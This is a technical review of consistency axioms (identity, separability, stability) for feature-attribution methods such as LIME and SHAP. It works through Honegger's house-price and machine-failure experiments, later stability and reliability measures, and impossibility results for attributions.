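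Separability applies even when two predictions are the same. If a model prices two different houses at 400,000, Honegger expects the attributions to differ, because the houses reached that price in different ways. However, the axiom applies only if the model has no more degrees of freedom than it needs to represent its prediction function. For example, if a fraud detector has a weather feature that it never uses, Honegger accepts that two card payments that differ only in the weather should get the same explanation.

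Honegger measures how often a method satisfies each axiom rather than grading it as pass or fail. For example, a method that breaks separability in ten out of 20,000 cases complies in 99.95% of them. Honegger treats compliance as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, since a perfectly consistent explanation can still confuse its reader.

### Putting a number on similarity

Identity and separability only require checking whether two lists are equal. Stability needs a measure of similarity, and Honegger uses a different one for each type of prediction.

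When the model predicts a number, the tester computes two square tables. One holds the distance between every pair of objects, including their predictions, and the other holds the distance between every pair of explanations. Column j of the first table shows how far each object is from object j, and column j of the second shows the same for the explanations. Spearman's rank correlation then compares the two columns by the order of their entries. Take house A and four others:

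| | House B | House C | House D | House E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by distance from A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rank by distance from A's explanation | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Each rank differs by 1, so the squared differences sum to 4 and, with n = 4,

ρ = 1 − 6 · 4 / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6

A ρ of 1 would mean that ranking the other houses by similarity to A gives the same order as ranking their explanations by similarity to A's. A ρ of −1 would mean that one order is the reverse of the other. The axiom requires only that ρ be above zero, and about half of the correlations would be positive even if the explanations were unrelated to the houses. The size of ρ is therefore more informative than the number of passes.

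The scale of the features also matters. In Honegger's house data, lot sizes reach 1.65 million square feet, while bedrooms reach 33. On the raw scale, two houses with the same lot size and price would count as close neighbours even if one had two bedrooms and the other ten.

When the model predicts a class, the tester sorts the explanations into as many clusters as there are classes, without using the classes as labels, and then checks whether the clusters match the classes. The tester measures the match with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of members two groups share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. Suppose the model predicts "pump failure" for ten machines. If the pump-failure cluster contains nine of their explanations and no others, the similarity is 9/10. If it also contains two explanations of other predictions, the similarity falls to 9/12.

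These calculations become impractical for large datasets. A distance table for 5,355 objects has about 29 million entries, while one for 218,115 objects has about 48 billion. Honegger therefore allows shortcuts:

- For identity, explain the same object several times, for a subset of the data or even for individual objects. Reading the documentation can also be enough. If the method uses a random process, or if the user has to fix a random seed to get the same answer twice, it fails.
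- For separability, remove duplicate objects, then look for duplicates among the explanations.
- For stability with classes, use k-means, which assigns each explanation to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. The centres start at the average explanation of each predicted class.
- For stability with numerical predictions, work on a random sample, or divide the predictions into ranges and treat these as classes.

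The starting point for k-means avoids random starts, but it biases the clusters towards the classes they are supposed to find unaided. High agreement is therefore somewhat easier to reach than it looks.

### House prices

Honegger first applied the framework to LIME and TreeSHAP using data on houses sold in King County, around Seattle, between May 2014 and May 2015. An XGBoost ensemble of 100 trees predicted the sale prices from 16 features. It explained 89% of the variation in price on the test set, with a root mean squared error of about $120,000, or 22% of the average price. Honegger considered high accuracy essential, arguing that there is little sense in explaining inaccurate predictions. But accuracy hardly matters for a test of consistency, because a method can explain an inaccurate model as consistently as an accurate one.

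| Result on 5,355 houses | LIME | TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: explanations that passed | 0 | 5,355 |
| Separability: violations among 28,670,670 ordered pairs | 134 | 28 |
| Stability: houses with ρ of zero or less | 4 | 0 |
| Lowest ρ | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Mean ρ | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Highest ρ | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The identity result is expected because LIME samples at random and TreeSHAP does not. But the score doesn't measure how much the explanations differ. LIME fails for the house whose explanation switches from the pool to the garage, and it would also fail if a single attribution changed in the sixth decimal place.

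The separability figures count ordered pairs, so each pair of houses appears twice. LIME therefore gave identical explanations to 67 distinct pairs and TreeSHAP to 14. These pairs involve at most 134 houses for LIME (2.5% of the test set) and 28 for TreeSHAP (0.5%). As shares of all pairs, the compliance rates are 99.9995% for LIME and 99.9999% for TreeSHAP. These rates look indistinguishable, and almost any method would score as well. The rate would still be 99.98% even if practically every house shared its explanation with one other house.

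The most informative difference is in the mean correlation ρ, which was 0.21 higher for TreeSHAP than for LIME. Only four houses failed the stability axiom under LIME, and none failed under TreeSHAP. LIME's bins may explain part of that difference in correlation, since they can give two nearly identical houses attributions with opposite signs.

### Machine failures

The second dataset covers 100 machines over a year, with hourly readings of voltage, rotation, pressure and vibration, as well as error codes and each machine's model and age. The task is to predict whether a machine is failing and, if so, which of four components is at fault. Failures are rare, so the great majority of rows belong to the class "no failure".

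Honegger explained two models of these data, an XGBoost ensemble and a multilayer perceptron (a neural network) with two hidden layers of 100 and 50 units. A third model, a network designed for sequences, predicted the failures best overall, but Honegger left it out of the test because its architecture made explanation methods very difficult to apply.

Computing time determined how much of the data each test could cover. For the trees, TreeSHAP produced over 200,000 explanations in seconds. TreeSHAP does not work on neural networks, so Honegger used KernelSHAP for the other model, which took more than five minutes per explanation on an ordinary computer. At that speed, the full test set of 218,115 rows would have taken over two years on one machine. Honegger instead drew a sample of 5,456 rows with the same class proportions, and explaining them still took more than two weeks on three cloud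 machines. LIME took only several seconds per explanation.

| Number of violations | Trees: LIME | Trees: TreeSHAP | Network: LIME | Network: KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations tested | 218,115 | 218,115 | 5,456 | 5,456 |
| Identity | 218,115 | 0 | 5,456 | 0 |
| Separability | 22,163 | 312 | 0 | 0 |
| Stability | 164 | 316 | 26 | 2 |

The separability figures here count duplicated explanations instead of pairs, so they are not comparable with those for the houses. LIME's 22,163 duplicates are 10.2% of the explanations tested, so 89.8% comply. The thesis reports 88.7%, apparently because it divides the violations by the number of explanations that passed (22,163/195,952 = 11.3%) instead of the number tested.

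LIME gave thousands of different objects identical explanations, even though it never gave the same object the same explanation twice in the identity test. This is puzzling because random sampling should make exact duplicates nearly impossible, and Honegger does not discuss it. One possible reason is that the separability test used a fixed random seed. With the same random draws, two machines that fall in the same bin for every feature would get the same or almost the same explanation. Rounding the attributions before comparing them could also produce matches.

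Honegger suggests that both methods produce more duplicates as the number of explanations grows, since the smaller sample had none. Sample size must play some part, because a larger set offers more potential matches, but it probably doesn't fully explain the result for LIME. If the network had produced duplicates as often as the trees did, the full data would have contained at least 11,000 duplicate pairs. The sample held one row in 40, so the chance of drawing both members of a pair was about 1 in 1,600, and the sample should have contained about seven pairs.

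The type of model probably explains the rest. A tree ensemble gives the same output for all inputs that pass the same tests, and TreeSHAP gives those inputs the same attributions. A neural network's output usually changes at least slightly whenever the input does. Identical TreeSHAP attributions for two machines can therefore be correct if the model did not distinguish between them, as in Honegger's weather example.

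On stability, the total number of violations favours LIME for the trees. Honegger looks at the agreement between clusters and classes separately, here with k-means:

| Predicted class | Trees: LIME | Trees: TreeSHAP | Network: LIME | Network: KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 0.9998 | 0.9993 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| Component 1 | 0.9252 | 0.9296 | 0.7368 | 0.9697 |
| Component 2 | 0.9270 | 0.9579 | 0.9333 | 1.0000 |
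| Component 3 | 0.9736 | 0.9929 | 0.9375 | 1.0000 |
| Component 4 | 0.9092 | 1.0000 | 0.7826 | 1.0000 |

For the trees, LIME leads only in the "no failure" class, but that class is so large that LIME also leads overall. If the five classes count equally, the averages are 0.947 for LIME and 0.976 for TreeSHAP. Honegger argues that stability in every class is more valuable than stability in the largest one. Maintenance engineers would presumably agree, because they need explanations of failures. But this judgement depends on how the explanations are used, and the axiom as written gives every object equal weight.

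The network scores reflect only a few failures. KernelSHAP's score of 0.9697 for component 1 equals 32/33, so a single misplaced explanation seems to account for the shortfall. LIME's lower scores involve more errors, but the classes are so small that a handful of errors can change the score substantially.

The stability scores also depend on the clustering algorithm. Honegger had planned to use hierarchical clustering with single linkage, which starts with each explanation in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose nearest members are closest. It put nearly all the explanations into one cluster and left four in clusters of their own. Honegger then switched to Ward's method, which merges clusters in a way that keeps the variance within them low. KernelSHAP's scores were the same as with k-means, but LIME's fell from 0.74 to 0.60 for component 1 and from 0.94 to 0.53 for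 component 3, so no single score describes its stability for component 3. Honegger takes KernelSHAP's unchanged scores as a further sign of SHAP's stability, which is reasonable because most algorithms will find groups that lie far apart.

### Why did KernelSHAP pass the identity test?

LIME and KernelSHAP both normally choose their perturbed inputs at random, so it is odd that LIME failed identity on all 5,456 objects while KernelSHAP passed on all of them. Honegger does not explain the difference. When discussing SHAP's weaknesses, Honegger calls it an exact approach that generates every combination of features, but the appendix to the thesis describes it as using sampling approximations.

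KernelSHAP would automatically pass if it evaluated all 2^19 = 524,288 combinations of the 19 features. The five-minute running time does not show whether it did, because the program could have spent that time on a great many combinations or on fewer combinations with many background rows each.

A random seed fixed inside the program would also have produced identical explanations. Under Honegger's rules, a method fails if the user has to fix the seed, but the rules don't cover a seed that the developer has already fixed. Honegger may also have explained only a few objects twice, since he used shortcuts for all three axioms on the failure data, and a second full run of KernelSHAP would have taken about another two weeks. In that case, the round figures of 0% and 100% would be extrapolations from a few objects or from the documentation.

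More recent evidence suggests that the perfect score does not hold for SHAP in general. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that explanations can differ substantially between repeated runs on the same instance and model. Measures based on the size of the attributions can miss this, because the sizes may look stable while the top features and their order change. TreeSHAP's result is more reliable because its calculation contains no random step.

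Honegger concludes that SHAP is more consistent than LIME in all three comparisons, and infers that its explanations are also more accurate and easier to interpret. A user study by Lundberg and Lee had ranked the two methods the same way, which Honegger takes as support for the framework. The measurements support the claim about consistency for two methods on two datasets, with the reservation about KernelSHAP. They do not directly support the inference about accuracy and ease of interpretation, because no people took part and no step compares an explanation with what the model does. Honegger acknowledges the missing user test and the small number of datasets and methods.

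### Later studies with the same axioms

ElShawi, Sherif and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability in healthcare*, applied the three axioms to six explanation methods on several healthcare datasets. Besides LIME and SHAP, they tested ILIME, a variant of LIME, and MAPLE, which fits a linear model to training cases that a tree ensemble treats as similar to the instance. The other two, Anchors and LORE, explain a prediction with if-then rules. The researchers also measured running time, and asked participants to detect bias in models and to judge how much they trusted the predictions.

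MAPLE scored highest on identity for every dataset and LIME scored lowest, which agrees with Honegger's result for LIME. MAPLE's score makes sense because it fits to existing cases instead of drawing new random samples around each instance.

However, LIME scored highest on separability for every dataset, whereas in Honegger's tests it had more violations than SHAP or tied with it at zero. The two findings are compatible if the studies handled randomness differently. A program that adds a little random noise to every attribution will almost never give two patients the same explanation, so it passes separability and fails identity. If LIME ran without a fixed seed, its high score would be weak evidence that it had found real differences between the patients.

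Including rule-based methods also affects the comparison, because Honegger designed the framework for methods that return a number for each feature. A rule such as "if blood pressure is above 140 and age is above 60, predict high risk" is useful partly because it covers many patients, all of whom may get the same explanation. Rule-based methods therefore lose points on separability for giving shared explanations, even though their designers intended this.

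No method was best on every measure. SHAP had the shortest average running time, SHAP and MAPLE helped participants most in detecting bias, and Anchors scored highest on trust. LIME led in separability but not in either of the measures that involved people. The results therefore do not support using one axiom as a proxy for usefulness, and an average over all the measures would mostly reflect the weights chosen for them.

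In *An Empirical Evaluation of AI Deep Explainable Tools*, Hailemariam, Yazdinejad and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP on neural networks, including a convolutional network for images. They used a table of diagnostic measurements (the Wisconsin breast cancer data) and chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. SHAP did slightly better on identity, separability and stability.

A slight advantage on identity is hard to reconcile with Honegger's gap between 0% and 100%. If LIME ran without a fixed seed and the test required exact equality, LIME should have failed almost completely, and a small gap would mean that SHAP nearly failed too. The gap could also be small if the test allowed minor differences, or if both programs used fixed seeds. Scores on the same axiom are comparable between studies only when the seeds, the tolerance and the number of repeated runs match.

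The same requirements also appear under other names. Gawantka and colleagues describe identity and separability in nearly the same words and attribute them to a 2022 taxonomy by Löfström and colleagues. Nauta and colleagues call identity "consistency" and use "continuity" for the requirement that similar inputs have similar explanations. Robnik-Sikonja and Bohanec use "consistency" for agreement between the explanations of different models, Honegger uses it for compliance with all three axioms, and in SHAP's theory it is a condition on marginal contributions. Calling a method "consistent" is therefore ambiguous unless the term is defined.

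Gawantka and colleagues also describe a graded alternative to identity, which they call reliability. One explains the same instance many times, for example 10, 100 or 1,000 times, and computes a confidence interval for each attribution:

mean ± 1.96 · σ / √c

where σ is the standard deviation over c runs. The average width of these intervals then summarises how much the explanation varies. Suppose an attribution averages 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.0065. After 100 runs the interval extends 0.0013 to either side, while a standard deviation of 0.1 would give 0.02. Honegger's identity test would score both methods at 0%. The width shrinks as the number of runs grows, so two methods need the same number of runs for a fair comparison. Other recent measures concentrate on the order of the features, including one in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), which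 finds SHAP the most stable method on the datasets it covers and uses "separability" for the gap between two features' attributions within a single explanation.

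## Are identity, separability and stability the right demands?

Honegger regards the three axioms as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. They are clearly not sufficient, because an "explanation" can satisfy all three without containing any information about the model. The claim that they are necessary is harder to defend, because correct explanations can violate each of them.

### An explanation that copies the input

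Suppose a program explains the predicted price of a house without calling the model, by returning the house's own feature values, rescaled to a common unit, as the attributions. Identity holds because the same row always gives the same list, and separability holds because different rows give different lists. Ranking the other houses by their distance from house A gives almost the same order as ranking them by how far their explanations are from A's, so the correlation ρ should be close to 1. It falls slightly short because Honegger includes the predicted price, one of 17 columns, in the distance between houses. TreeSHAP, which does describe the model, had a mean ρ of 0.70 on the same data.

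A program that copies the input as its explanation may fail the version of stability for classes, because the copies may not form one cluster per class. It can pass if it numbers the classes and adds 1,000 times the predicted class's number to the first attribution. The explanations then fall into widely separated clusters that match the predicted classes exactly. The program now uses the model's predictions, but its output still doesn't show what led to them.

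*A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) lists identity and separability among the criteria that capture whether an explanation is correct. But a method that returns a copy of the input as its explanation satisfies both axioms without explaining the model's prediction. The axioms only compare explanations with each other, so a tester can check them without changing an input and observing the model's response.

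*Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) makes the related point that a method that gives every instance the same explanation, however wrong, is perfectly stable. Separability rules out this method, but adding a millionth of each feature value to the constant explanation is enough to make it pass.

### When identical explanations are correct

Honegger assumes that the model has no superfluous degrees of freedom, which exempts cases such as the two card payments that differ only in the weather, a feature the fraud model ignores. The exemption is needed because the two payments can get the same explanation. The dummy axiom gives the weather an attribution of zero in both cases, and with marginal removal the other attributions are equal too.

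Taken literally, the assumption behind separability concerns the model's parameters, and neural networks violate it. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the parameters but none of the outputs. Separability would therefore not have applied to Honegger's own network.

The weather example suggests a milder assumption, that the model uses every feature. Separability then applies to more models, but correct explanations can still violate it. A decision tree that tests only whether a house is larger than 100 m² uses the floor area, yet TreeSHAP correctly gives houses of 120 and 130 m² the same attributions. Smooth models can also give different inputs the same attributions. If a patient's predicted risk grows with the square of the distance from an ideal weight, and the baseline is that weight, patients 5 kg above and 5 kg below it get the same attribution.

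Honegger suggests that sensitivity and implementation invariance, the axioms behind Integrated Gradients, would guarantee the assumption. But the assumption is about the model, and those axioms constrain the explanation method. One part of sensitivity even makes duplicate explanations more likely, since it requires zero attribution for any feature the model ignores.

Honegger's other defence is to measure how often a method complies instead of failing it outright. This makes the penalty for correct duplicates smaller, but each one still lowers the method's score. TreeSHAP's 312 duplicates in the machine data may all have been correct. Adding a millionth of each feature's value to that feature's attribution would remove the duplicates and barely affect the other two scores, but it would make the explanations slightly less accurate.

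A requirement in the opposite direction is easier to justify. Two objects should get the same explanation if they have the same v(S) for every set S. Any method that calculates its attributions exactly from v satisfies this requirement. Copying the input as the explanation does not, because the two card payments then get different explanations.

### Repeating the same error

Taking more samples can make the sampling error of a random method as small as one likes, although Honegger argues that a method with a random element "cannot possibly be accurate". If the sampled differences in IME have a standard deviation of 0.2, an attribution has a standard error of 0.063 with ten samples and 0.002 with 10,000. The ten-sample version can still score higher on identity, even though its typical error is 32 times as large. It scores 100% with a fixed seed, while the 10,000-sample version scores 0% without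 one because it will almost never return exactly the same attributions twice.

Honegger's rule against seeds fixed by the user excludes this trick, but it makes the result depend on the program's code as well as its explanations. Two programs could return the same attributions for every house, but one would fail because its user had set the seed.

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) adopts identity and separability from Honegger and notes that identity favours methods without randomness. Such methods can still depend on arbitrary choices. The version of TreeSHAP that uses the tree's structure can give different attributions for two trees that compute the same function, even though it gives the same attributions every time it is run on the same tree. For methods that sample, a more useful requirement is that the sampling error stay below a stated margin, which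 can be checked by running the method repeatedly.

### Two reasons for one prediction

The class version of stability requires one cluster of explanations per class, so it penalises a model that makes the same prediction for two distinct reasons.

Suppose a model predicts a failure if a machine's vibration is high or its voltage is low. With a healthy machine as the baseline, 100 machines get these Shapley values:

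| Machines | Number | Vibration | Voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| High vibration | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Low voltage | 10 | 0 | 1 |

These explanations describe the model exactly. Ward's method always merges the clusters that add least to the squared distances within clusters. Merging the two failure groups would add 10, while merging either of them with the healthy machines would add only 8.9. One failure group therefore ends up with the healthy machines, and the similarity score for "failure" is 10/20 = 0.5.

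K-means gives a perfect score here because it starts from the average explanation of each class, so the classes are already separated. It misgroups machines if one of the reasons for failure is rare. With 18 high-vibration failures and 2 low-voltage ones, the average failure explanation is (0.9, 0.1). The low-voltage explanation (0, 1) is closer to the healthy machines' (0, 0) than to that average, so k-means groups those two machines with the healthy ones and the score drops to 0.9. Allowing more clusters than classes, and checking that no cluster mixes two classes, would avoid the problem.

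### Stability at a sharp boundary

Suppose a bank approves only applicants with an income of at least €30,000, and half of all applicants qualify. With marginal removal, income gets an attribution of −0.5 for someone who earns €29,990 and +0.5 for someone who earns €30,010. These two applicants are almost identical but get opposite explanations. Both explanations are correct, and a method that gave the applicants similar attributions would misdescribe the decision.

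Comparing only similar inputs with the same prediction doesn't fully remove this conflict. Suppose a medical model predicts high risk for patients aged 65 or over if their blood pressure is high, and for younger patients if their cholesterol is high. The baseline is a 40-year-old with normal values for both. Two patients, aged 64 and 66, have high blood pressure and high cholesterol:

| Patient's age | Prediction | Age | Blood pressure | Cholesterol |
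|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 66 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The prediction is the same, but half the credit moves from cholesterol to blood pressure because the model applies a different rule. For this reason, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that explanations should differ wherever the model's behaviour differs. They give the example of a small neural network in which slightly perturbed inputs keep their predicted class, but some of their internal representations move close to those of the other class.

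Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, think the answer depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model may want an exact account of what influenced the output, including unstable influences. But someone who also wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs an explanation that focuses on what the model uses consistently, and they argue that this explanation may need to be more stable than the model.

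That extra stability comes from describing a wider neighbourhood. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves this for SmoothGrad and C-LIME, which add random noise to the input. If G is the model's largest gradient and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the attributions change by at most G/(2σ) per unit of distance between inputs. Doubling σ halves this bound. With very wide noise, an applicant near the bank's income limit gets almost the same explanation as one far from it, so the explanation no longer shows where the income limit is.

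### How fast can attributions change?

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derive an upper limit on how much the attributions can differ between two inputs x and x′:

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ g · h · ‖x − x′‖

The double bars denote ordinary straight-line distance. The factor g depends on how the method removes features, and h on how it summarises the values v(S):

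| Choice | Factor |
|---|---|
| Baseline or marginal removal | g = L |
| Conditional removal | g = L + 2BM |
| Shapley value, Banzhaf value or removing one feature | h = 2√d |
| Mean of v(S) over sets containing the feature | h = √d |

L is the model's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of distance between inputs. B is the largest magnitude the output can have, which is 1 for a probability. M limits how quickly the distribution of the missing features can change as the known features change.

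The proof for baseline and marginal removal assumes that the model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. Each v(S) then has the same limit, because averaging over replacement values cannot make the output more sensitive. Each attribution is a weighted average of some values v(S) minus a weighted average of others, so it changes by at most 2L per unit. The vector of all d attributions therefore changes by at most 2L√d per unit, measured by Euclidean distance.

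The result is a worst case, and Lin and colleagues call it conservative. With 16 features and L = 0.1, it limits the change in attributions to 0.8 per unit, but for a linear model with marginal removal the change never exceeds 0.1.

The guarantee is weaker for conditional removal because a small change in a known feature can shift the likely values of the others. For two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.8, M is about 1.05. If the classifier has L = 0.1, the factor g then rises from 0.1 to 2.2. With a correlation of 0.99, g rises to about 10.

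The theorem also requires L to be finite. That holds for most neural networks but not for decision trees, whose output jumps at each split. The guarantee therefore covers neither the bank's income limit nor the XGBoost models that Honegger tested.

A method that assigns zero to every feature is perfectly robust. Lin and colleagues exclude it by requiring each attribution to lie between the feature's smallest and largest marginal contributions. Every linear rule with this property has the same factor h = 2√d, so switching between them does not improve the guarantee. A second bound, which covers errors in the values v(S) themselves, does differ between these rules. If total error is the square root of the sum of squared errors, then with ten features the total error in the attributions is at most 0.06 times the total error in v for the Banzhaf value, 0.45 times for the Shapley value and 3.3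 times for removing one feature.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the robustness of attributions depends largely on the robustness of the model. When they trained neural networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower L, the Shapley attributions became more stable on wine-quality and handwritten-digit data. Unstable explanations can therefore be a reason to change the model, although a bank that smoothed its income limit would also be changing its decisions.

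### Stability near one instance

Honegger's ρ compares an object with every other object in the dataset, so it reveals little about what happens very close to it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure local stability by searching for the nearby input whose explanation differs most, relative to its distance:

L̂(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a small distance ε of x

Here e(x) is the list of attributions. When features have only a few possible values, as categorical features do, small continuous changes make little sense, so a second version searches only among real cases within ε of x. Neither version has an ideal value, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the numbers only to compare methods.

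They found most methods unstable, and perturbation methods more so than gradient methods. When they added noise to images of handwritten digits, the predicted probabilities barely changed, but the explanations from LIME and occlusion changed a lot. Gradient explanations could also be unstable. Two versions of a dog photograph that people could hardly tell apart got probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307 for the same breed, but their gradient maps were very different.

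The tabular tests of LIME and SHAP used random forests, whose output jumps at each split, so part of the measured instability may correctly describe the model. Sampling noise also inflates the ratio of the change in explanation to the distance between inputs. If LIME returns ten attributions, each with a standard error of 0.0065, two independent runs on the same input typically differ by about 0.03. Noise of that size gives a ratio of 0.3 when the inputs are 0.1 apart and 30 when they are 0.001 apart. A search for the largest ratio can therefore find sampling noise rather than sensitivity to the input.

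Agarwal and colleagues propose three relative measures. Each divides the percentage change in the attributions by the change in either the input, the model's internal representation, or its output before conversion to a class. As before, the measure is the largest ratio near x, so a higher value means less stability. With the output version, the explanation can change sharply without getting a high value if the output also changes sharply, which resolves the conflict at the bank's income limit.

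The output version would report severe instability for the two patients because the model's output is 1 for both, even though both explanations are correct. The representation version could detect that the model applied a different rule, but it requires access to the model's internals. Someone with only the outputs could instead compare the two patients' values of v(S), which differ for two of the eight sets of features.

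Agarwal and colleagues use percentage changes to compare methods whose attributions have different scales, but this gives tiny attributions a lot of influence. A rise from 0.001 to 0.003 is a 200% change, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.40 is only a 20% change.

They compared six attribution methods and a random control on data about credit, bail and income, using 100 test cases per dataset and 50 perturbed copies of each. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output measures, by an average of 12.7%. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, so some advantage was to be expected.

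### Four axioms for reliability

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, extend stability to changes in the features, the model and the data. They state four axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Small perturbations | A little noise in the input changes the explanation only a little |
| Redundancy | Merging two features that carry the same information leaves the explanation consistent |
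| Smooth evolution | As the changes caused by retraining or similar updates shrink to zero, the reliability score approaches 1 |
| Distribution shift | A small shift in the data changes the average explanation only a little |

To calculate the score, the Explanation Reliability Index, one applies random small changes of a chosen kind and averages the distance between the old and new explanations. This average is the drift Δ, and the index is

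ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

A drift of 0 gives an index of 1, and a drift of 0.25 gives 0.8. The index depends on the units unless the distance measure corrects for them. If the attributions for a house price drift by $5,000, the index is 0.0002 in dollars but 0.17 in thousands of dollars.

Each of the four axioms adds less to the others than the list suggests. The formal versions of the first and last both assume a fixed limit on how fast the explanation can change, and both conclusions follow from that assumption. The formal version of smooth evolution constrains the formula for the score, and 1/(1 + Δ) satisfies it with any explanation method.

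The redundancy axiom adds something, but its formal version conflicts with the Shapley axioms. Suppose a model returns x1 + x2, the two features are copies of each other with a value of 1, and the baseline is 0. Each feature gets an attribution of 1. If we merge them into one feature with a value of 2, it gets an attribution of 2. Sengupta and colleagues delete the second attribution before comparing, so they compare 1 with 2. A method could pass only by giving x1 the full 2 and x2 nothing, which breaks symmetry. Adding the two attributions before comparing would remove the conflict in this example.

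It is also unclear whether attributions should be stable under retraining, because the new model may make the same predictions for different reasons. Lin and colleagues prove that the Shapley values of two models differ by at most 2√d times the largest difference between their outputs. For baseline and marginal removal, this largest difference is taken over every possible input, including unrealistic ones, so agreement on real cases alone does not guarantee similar attributions.

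Sengupta and colleagues report widespread instability in gradient and Shapley methods, and consistently higher reliability for measures of statistical dependence such as mutual information. But they note that mutual information does not produce attributions for individual instances. A measure that describes the whole dataset barely changes when one instance changes slightly, so it is stable in the same way as the constant explanation. They present the index as a complement to tests of faithfulness, not a replacement.

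### How much of a ranking can we trust?

For methods that sample at random, *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, by Conti, Parafita and Brando, replaces the pass-or-fail identity test with a more informative measure, the number of top features that keep their order when the program runs again. They explain each instance repeatedly and estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution. The distance between two distributions is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number for which the distributions of every pair of features in the top k are at least a set distance apart. They set this distance to 0.9.

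If both attributions are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, a distance of 0.9 means their averages differ by about 2.7σ. A single run then puts the two features in the wrong order about 3% of the time.

The definition does not guarantee that the right features are in the top k. Suppose three attributions average 0.30, 0.20 and 0.19, each with a standard deviation of 0.0065. The first two are far apart, but the distance between the second and third is only 0.72, so k is 2. Yet the third feature takes second place in about one run in seven. A group version of the definition, which compares every feature in the top k with every feature outside it, would detect this.

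Conti, Parafita and Brando ran each method 50 times on 50 instances from each of four datasets, with the same number of samples for LIME and SHAP. These are the results for a random forest:

| Dataset | SHAP has the higher k | Equal | LIME has the higher k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Heart disease | 64% | 10% | 26% |
| Mobile phones | 84% | 12% | 4% |

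SHAP also led for the three other types of model tested. On the churn and diabetes data, SHAP used enough samples to return practically the same attributions every time. Those two results therefore show how quickly its sampling error disappears, but provide little evidence about whether its explanations are better in other respects.

They acknowledge that a completely unfaithful method can get the highest possible k if it always returns the same distinct numbers. Copying the input would achieve this for any instance whose feature values all differ. Conversely, a faithful method gets a low k if the features are about equally important. The distance can also be large when only the spread differs. If two attributions have the same average but one has a standard deviation 12 times as large as the other, their distance exceeds 0.9, although neither feature ranks reliably above the other.

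*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses "stability" for a property that one can check only by querying the model. The explanation is a set of features that the method marks as important, and its stability rate is the probability that adding up to r more features leaves the prediction unchanged. If an explanation marks 5 of the 20 words in a message and r is 2, there are 121 equally likely ways to add at most two of the other words. If 12 of them change the prediction, the rate is about 90%. In one example, LIME and SHAP marked largely the same features but had very different stability rates. An explanation that marks every feature has a perfect rate because there is nothing left to add, so the rate is informative only for explanations of limited size.

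## Do explanations that satisfy axioms tell us how the model behaves?

Satisfying the Shapley axioms doesn't guarantee that an attribution shows how the prediction would change if a feature changed, or whether it would change at all. A doctor who reads that a patient's drug dose has an attribution of +0.3 will probably still conclude that a higher dose would raise the predicted risk, or at least that the prediction responds to the dose. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that attributions from a wide class of methods can be no better than random guessing for questions like these.

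### Three models with the same attribution

The theorem applies to every method that is linear and complete (another word for efficient), including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It assumes a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily meet. The theorem concerns the model's behaviour near the instance, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output, which someone needs to know to reverse an unfavourable decision. Another such question is whether the output responds to a feature at all, which helps identify spurious features such as the header words in the newsgroup messages.

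One feature is enough to see why the attributions fail. Let the doses in the data be spread evenly from 0 to 10 mg, and let the patient take 5 mg. Three models all output 0.8 for this patient and 0.5 on average, and each follows a straight line between 4 and 6 mg:

| Model near 5 mg | Output at 4 mg | Output at 5 mg | Output at 6 mg | Average over all other doses | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
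| Rising | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.425 | 0.3 |
| Falling | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.425 | 0.3 |
| Flat | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.425 | 0.3 |

With a single feature, completeness fixes the attribution at 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, whatever the model does between 4 and 6 mg. Any rule for reading the attribution therefore has the same input for all three models. If a rule returns "rising" with probability p, it is right about the first model with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, as they would if the answer were chosen by a coin flip. In general, by the theorem, the worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present plus the worst-case chance of correctly ruling it out when it is absent cannot exceed 1.

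If a model adds a function of the dose to functions of the other features, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give the dose the same attribution as if its function were the whole model. So the three curves can still get the same attribution in a model with a hundred features. For Integrated Gradients, which uses a fixed baseline instead of the average, the curves only have to agree at the baseline and at 5 mg.

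The theorem requires models whose output far from the patient can compensate for any change nearby, so it does not apply to linear models. It also does not cover LIME or the plain gradient, because they are not complete. The gradient distinguishes the three models in the example, with slopes of 0.1, −0.1 and 0 per mg, but it would not detect a jump at 5.1 mg.

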